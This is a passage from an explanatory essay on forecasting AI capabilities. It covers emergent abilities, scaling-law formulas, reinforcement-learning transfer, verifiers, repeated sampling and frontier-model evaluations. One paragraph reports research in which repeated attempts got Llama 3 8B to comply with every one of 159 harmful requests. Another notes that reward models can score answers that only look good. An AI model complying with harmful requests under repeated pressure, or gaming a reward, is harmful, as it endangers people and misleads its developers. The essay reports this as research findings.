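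Of the 67 tasks that jumped, 42 did so only with PaLM. Before PaLM, those 42 would have been counted as flat along with the other 45, so one new family of models removed nearly half the tasks from the flat list. The remaining 45 include ARC, Python programming, multi-step arithmetic and finding checkmate in one move. Models have since become very good at programming, so a task's place on that list doesn't show a permanent limit either. Visual reasoning had the largest share of flat tasks, 8 out of 13, but the models tested were language models that didn't process images. Wei and colleagues wrote that some abilities may never emerge, and that others may emerge and then level off below a useful standard.

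Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined published results for 46 tasks and found that performance followed a straight line against a transformed measure of the loss for 39% of them. On the rest, scores fell with scale, changed direction, showed no trend, were noisy or rose suddenly. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could also change the trend completely.

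That last finding can support the opposite conclusion, because if small changes in the set-up turn an orderly curve into a disorderly one, much of the disorder may come from the test rather than the skill. Held and colleagues' experiment with MMLU suggests the same, since the question format greatly affected how well scale explained the loss. Krajewski and colleagues also got accurate short-range forecasts, but only from runs that were already clearly above chance. The 39% figure is best read as describing benchmarks as researchers commonly use them. Better tests would probably raise it, but nobody has shown by how much.

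### Whether a flat curve contains a warning

One response to disorderly curves is a more flexible formula. Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, describe a curve as a series of straight stretches on logarithmic axes, joined by bends. With one bend and one input x, such as compute, the error is

y = b · x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x^(c₁) / d)^(1/f))^(−f)

The slope is −c₀ well before the bend, where the last factor is almost exactly 1, and −(c₀ + c₁) well after it. The constant d sets where the bend comes, and f sets how sharp it is. A smaller f gives a sharper bend. For a skill whose performance is flat at first, c₀ is zero.

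The formula shows why a sharp bend is harder to foresee than a gentle one. Suppose c₁ = 1 and a model has a tenth of the compute at which the bend occurs. If the bend is gentle (f = 1), it has already lowered the error by 9%, which a careful experiment could detect. If it is sharp (f = 0.2), it has lowered the error by only two parts in a million, and no test has enough questions to detect a difference that small.

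Caballero and colleagues tested this on sparse parity, a problem in which a network has to find the few relevant digits in a long string of zeros and ones. The network typically trains for a long time with no visible progress. The formula predicted the later fall in error well when some of the fitted points lay close enough to the bend. The same condition applied when they simulated the problem without any noise. More training runs and more test questions therefore won't reveal a sharp jump that is still far away.

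On language tasks, the full formula extrapolated better than two standard laws and three simplified versions of itself in eight out of nine cases. But those cases were text prediction, a word-prediction test and an average over eight common-sense tests, all of which change fairly smoothly. The result therefore provides little evidence about how well the formula would predict narrow skills on which models still score at chance.

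*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) replaces formulas with a small neural network trained on the records of 144 training runs. All three researchers from the 39% study also worked on it. The network takes a model's accuracy on a task during the first fifth of a run, along with the probabilities the model gives to words in ordinary text, and predicts the accuracy for the rest of the run. Over 66 tasks, its average error was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for the usual S-shaped curve, even though the curve was given the true future loss. In predicting which of two runs would end up better, the network was right 77% of the time and the S-curve 64%.

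The network also did well on tasks it had never seen, which suggests that curves have typical shapes that a predictor can learn. But there were probably few jumps for it to predict. The models in its training records had at most a billion parameters, and their MMLU scores varied so little that always guessing the average gave an error of only 3.9 points. The tasks all involved classification. Going from a fifth of a run to its end is a fivefold increase in compute, or about 17 months at Aschenbrenner's growth rate.

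Another way to foresee a jump is to make it happen in smaller models. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) gave small models extra training on a task (fine-tuning) before testing them. These models rose above chance at a lower level of general capability than models that saw only a few examples in the prompt, and more training examples lowered that level further. The researchers measured how the level changed with the number of examples, then extrapolated to estimate where it would be without fine-tuning. On four benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, small models alone were enough in some cases to predict whether a model with up to four times as much compute would have risen above chance.

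Van Adrichem and colleagues' hints work on the same principle, because they make the rise appear already in small models. Their best forecast covered a thousandfold increase in compute, compared with fourfold for the fine-tuning method, but it applied to only one test and one series of models.

Both methods move the bend to a scale where there are models to measure, which gets around the condition that Caballero and colleagues found. They need solved examples, which exist for school mathematics but are scarce for business judgment or learning on the job. They also assume that later models will differ from earlier ones mainly in scale. If fine-tuning and hints leave a skill at chance, the forecaster learns only that the rise isn't near for models trained in the same way.

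## What reinforcement learning and longer reasoning do for weak skills

Pretraining spreads compute over a broad mix of text, so most skills benefit from some of it. Developers can focus reinforcement learning compute on chosen tasks, and users can use inference compute on a single hard question. Either can make a weak skill improve faster or slower with added compute than it did in pretraining.

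### Answers that a program can check

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each training problem, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Toner credits good reward signals with the fast progress in mathematics and code, including gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A business strategy is harder to score because it may take years to find out whether it worked. If she is right, more reinforcement learning will widen the gap between skills that are easy to check and those that are hard to check, unless gains in the first group carry over to the second.

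*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) makes the distinction more precise. A task can have many acceptable answers and still be checkable, but it isn't fully checkable when the right verdict depends on something missing from the question. Two families might send the same request for a summer plan, and one might like a plan that the other rejects because they hate long drives. No fixed checker that sees only the request and the plan can be right for both families. Adding the preference to the request would solve this problem, so part of the difficulty is missing context.

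Some answers are also much easier to check than to find. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) used language models as checkers and found this to be true of Sudoku, logic puzzles and two sets of mathematics problems. For factual recall, checking an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as giving it, so a model that doesn't know a fact can't correct itself by checking its own answers, though an outside answer key would help.

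Developers can build checkers for skills that lacked them. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes one for computer use that agrees with people as often as they agree with each other. One earlier checker accepted at least 45% of failed attempts and another at least 22%, while the new one accepted almost none. *Veritas* (2026) generates checkers automatically, because most tasks collected from real use come without one. On four benchmarks, its checkers agreed with the official verdicts better than checkers from seven other systems did. On Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, the generated checkers mostly erred by rejecting correct solutions. All four benchmarks judge a solution by running it, so the result doesn't extend to strategy or taste. The researchers have yet to test whether models improve more when they train with these checkers.

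### How far the gains carry over

A skill without checkable answers can still improve if training on mathematics or code carries over to it. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compares four models, specialised in mathematics, code, database queries and general reasoning. Each was tested on the other three domains, and in nine of the twelve pairings the specialised model did better than the original model. The comparison uses a statistical lower bound on accuracy, not the raw score. Training on mathematics helped the other domains most, but training on those domains left mathematics unchanged or made it worse. All four domains have checkable answers, however, so the results don't test transfer to skills without them.

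*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) comes closer to such a test by varying the training questions and the source of the reward separately. The reward came either from a verifier, which checks the final answer, or from a reward model, which estimates how good an answer is. Training on chat questions scored by a reward model improved mathematics and code almost as much as training on mathematics problems scored by a verifier. On open-ended tasks, the source of the reward made a large difference. The gains with a verifier levelled off whichever training questions were used, while the gains with a reward model grew as the training questions became more open-ended.

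This partly supports Toner's argument, because open-ended skills stopped improving when training used only checkable rewards. It also suggests a reward model as a remedy, although such a model can give high scores to answers that only look good. The trained models had at most 8 billion parameters and answered in a single turn without extended reasoning.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues reported results on a wider range of skills. They trained one copy of Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model, on 48,000 mathematics problems, and another on the same problems plus 5,000 programming problems. In each of 200 steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 512 problems, or about 1.6 million answers in all. They gave Gemma-3-12B the same mathematics training. The table gives percentage scores on some of the 18 tests.

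| Test | Qwen3 before | Qwen3, mathematics | Qwen3, mathematics and code | Gemma 3 before | Gemma 3, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 46.2 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 36.7 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 72.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 11.8 | 53.6 | 61.1 | 52.3 | 78.6 |
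| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 20.6 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 56.7 | 69.3 | 68.1 |
| HaluEval (spotting false claims) | 35.8 | 29.1 | 30.6 | 61.2 | 60.2 |

Mathematics training raised Qwen3's average score by 12 points on the four mathematics tests, and by about 3 points on both the three programming tests and the five tests of knowledge and planning. Its scores rose on 8 of the 14 tests outside mathematics and fell on the other 6. Gemma improved on only 4 of the 14, though it had also gained little in mathematics. The two models' scores moved in opposite directions on 8 of the 14 tests, even though both models trained on the same problems. So whether mathematics training helps planning depends on the model.

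Some of the largest changes probably reflect the form of the answers. Qwen3's fourfold rise on CoQA may come largely from answering in the expected form, since its reading is very unlikely to have improved that much. On ToolUse, the trained model sometimes made the right call, but the grader marked it wrong because the model then invented further interaction and called the tool again. Other losses look like real errors. In one HaluEval question, the untrained model caught the false claim that *First for Women* was founded before *Arthur's Magazine*, but the trained model accepted it, even though the background text dated *Arthur's Magazine* to the 1840s.

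Cheng and colleagues attribute the mixed results to a change in which methods the model uses. On 240 questions, the average number of different methods in up to 16 answers to each question fell from 3.2 to 2.7 after training. In their simplified theory, long training keeps only the methods that the training problems favour, in their original relative proportions. Suppose a model approaches a new kind of task in three ways, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and only the second works. The chance of success rises from 30% to 30/80, or 38%, if training keeps the first two methods, but falls to zero if it keeps the first and third.

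### A straight line or a plateau

Even when a skill gains from reinforcement learning, it is hard to tell how long the gains will last. Researchers use two formulas for the score R after an amount of compute C:

straight line: R = R₀ + s · ln(C / C_ref)

levelling off: R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the score before reinforcement learning. In the first formula, s is a constant slope and C_ref sets the position of the line. In the second, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets the steepness. The middle of the second curve is nearly straight when compute is on a logarithmic axis, so both formulas can fit the same data over that range.

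Cheng and colleagues fitted a levelling-off curve and a straight line to the first 200 steps. For the copy trained on mathematics and code, the curve explained 98.7% of the variance in the AIME 2024 scores and the straight line explained 98.1%. The next table shows values calculated from the two fitted curves at different amounts of compute. The fitted data probably ended near 5,000 GPU-hours.

| GPU-hours | Levelling off | Straight line |
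|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 33% | 32% |
| 2,500 | 42% | 40% |
| 5,000 | 45% | 47% |
| 10,000 | 46% | 54% |
| 50,000 | 47% | 69% |

Up to 5,000 GPU-hours, the curves differ by at most about two points. With 32 attempts at each of 30 questions, chance alone can move a score by that much. At ten times that compute, the forecasts differ by 22 points.

To test which curve was right, Cheng and colleagues continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The copy trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line. The copy trained on both subjects levelled off on mathematics and planning, so the straight line increasingly overestimated its scores. It still did better than the other copy, scoring 46% against 33% on AIME 2024 at step 200. A plateau can therefore be specific to one training run, and a different mix of problems may raise it. Forecasts for programming and planning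 were less reliable than those for mathematics.

The fitted ceilings are even less certain. For the copy trained on both subjects, the estimated ceiling on LiveCodeBench was 48.5% with compute measured in GPU-hours, but 38.0% with it measured in training steps. That copy had already reached 36.7%, so the first estimate leaves it about 12 points to gain and the second about one.

A record like this is too short to show whether progress will continue or is approaching a plateau. The data fit both a steady rise and a levelling-off curve, so they are consistent with weak skills either catching up or staying behind.

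### Many tries at one problem

Inference compute raises a similar question about single problems. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent. The chance that it still hasn't solved the problem after k tries is

(1 − p)^k

| Chance per try (p) | Tries (k) | Chance that every try fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 35% |
| 0.001 | 10 | 99% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 37% |
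| 0 | any number | 100% |

A problem that a model has a p = 0.001 chance of solving on each try is slow. It takes about a hundred times as many tries as one with p = 0.1, but more compute will eventually solve it. A problem with p = 0 is flat, and no number of tries helps. After 100 failures the two are nearly impossible to tell apart, because a model with p = 0.001 fails 100 times in a row 90% of the time. Cheng and colleagues calculate that even 1,024 failures in a row show only that p is below about 0.0029, at 95% confidence.

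Having a model try a problem many times is useful only if someone can pick out the right answer. For code, a program can do this by testing a thousand attempts, but hardly anyone will read a thousand business plans to find the best one. Spending compute on repeated tries therefore also helps more with skills whose results are easy to check.

The same arithmetic affects reinforcement learning. With 16 answers per problem, a model with a 10% chance of getting each answer right gets at least one right 81% of the time, while a model with a 0.1% chance does so less than 2% of the time. If all 16 are simply marked wrong, they receive the same reward, which gives no signal about which answers were better. Direct training therefore favours skills at which the model already sometimes succeeds, unless the reward gives partial credit or the developer starts with easier problems.

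Training on one skill can still change a model's chance of success per try on another. In BoxNet, a set of planning puzzles about moving boxes, Gemma failed one puzzle in all 1,024 tries. After training on mathematics, it solved that puzzle in 749 of 1,024. Across 100 puzzles, the number it solved at least once rose from 16 to 30, although its average success per try fell from 9.1% to 7.3%. Qwen3, by contrast, solved one programming problem in 375 of 1,024 tries before training on mathematics and code, but never afterward, because all its programs ran out of time.

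### How many fast curves make one slow curve

On a single problem, the chance that every try fails falls exponentially with the number of tries. Across a whole benchmark, failure often falls much more slowly, as a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain the difference by how the chance of solving a problem in one try varies among problems.

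After k tries, a model has probably solved most problems with p well above 1/k and few of those with p well below it. The average failure rate therefore depends on how many problems have a very small p. If the density of problems near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), the failure rate eventually falls in proportion to k^(−b). (Strictly, the law describes the negative logarithm of the average success rate, which is almost equal to the failure rate once failures are rare.)

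In the simplest case, p is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate after k tries is then exactly 1/(k + 1), or about 9% after 10 tries and 1% after 100, so b is 1. If more of the problems are nearly impossible, b is lower. When b is 0.3, each tenfold increase in tries only halves the failure rate.

Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed that the failure rate on single problems falls exponentially, using data from small language models on 128 mathematics problems. They found the same pattern in attempts to make chatbots comply with 159 harmful requests. One chatbot, Llama 3 8B, complied with every request within the allowed number of tries. No group of requests was nearly impossible to get past it, and the average failure rate of the attempts fell faster than a power law.

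A slowly improving average can therefore include some problems that are close to being solved and others that need a million tries. It can also include problems that the model never solves. If 10% of the problems have p = 0, the failure rate will level off at 10%, but the curve may look like an ordinary power law until it gets close to that level. Schaeffer and colleagues can forecast the curve from far fewer tries by fitting a distribution to the success rates. But for problems with p below one divided by the number of tries, they know only how many there are, so the forecast depends on the assumed shape of the distribution.

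### Reaching new tasks or solving old ones better

When a newer model scores higher than its predecessor, it may be solving new tasks, or solving the old ones with less compute or more often. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) separated these kinds of progress in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models released from May 2025 to March 2026, with 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. They also used earlier results from ten models on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system to find a hidden string of text.

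Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves at least twice. Efficiency is the number of output tokens it needs for those tasks, and reliability is how often it succeeds on them. The table shows the estimated change from the oldest model to the newest for a task of average difficulty.

| Test | Reach | Tokens per solution | Reliability | Reach grew more on harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | +63 points | no clear change | +61 points | yes |
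| Capture the flag | +49 | −75% | +22 | yes |
| Terminal-Bench | +25 | −33% | +15 | yes |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | no clear change | +22 | no |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | +10 | −49% | no clear change | no |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | +4 | −19% | +10 | no clear difference |

Newer models could solve more tasks on every test, and on three tests the gains were concentrated on the harder tasks. That concentration is partly a ceiling effect. Every model could solve 50 of the 86 Terminal-Bench tasks, for example, so most of the room for improvement was on the harder ones. Still, within a year newer models could solve many tasks that older models could not, as the transient view predicts. The FrontierMath estimates are rough because the sample had only 12 tasks, and some of them may have been in the newer models' training data.

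Newer models also tended to gain more points than older ones from each tenfold increase in inference tokens on the three tests where the hardest tasks gained most, but hardly more on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench. This fits Toner's argument, since a program checks the answers on the first three tests and a language model grades the other two. But the first three also let models use tools, and the trend was weak on SWE-Bench Pro, which has both automatic checks and tools. The comparison therefore can't establish that checkability caused the difference.

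The token budget can also distort a comparison between skills. Raising the budget from the usual 1 million tokens to 10 million added about 12 points on average on FrontierMath, while going from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added 0.3 points on HealthBench. A test with a small budget would understate recent progress in mathematics but not in medicine.

HealthBench showed the least improvement in this study, with scores at the largest budget hardly rising with release date. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the models may lack medical knowledge, that the grader may miss improvements, or that the test set-up may suit the models badly. But when they divided the same budget among ten separate attempts and counted the best one, the share of questions with a good answer rose from 50% to 78%. In long attempts, models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. So part of the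 weakness is that models fail to recognise good answers, and a reliable way to choose among answers could raise the score without any new medical knowledge.
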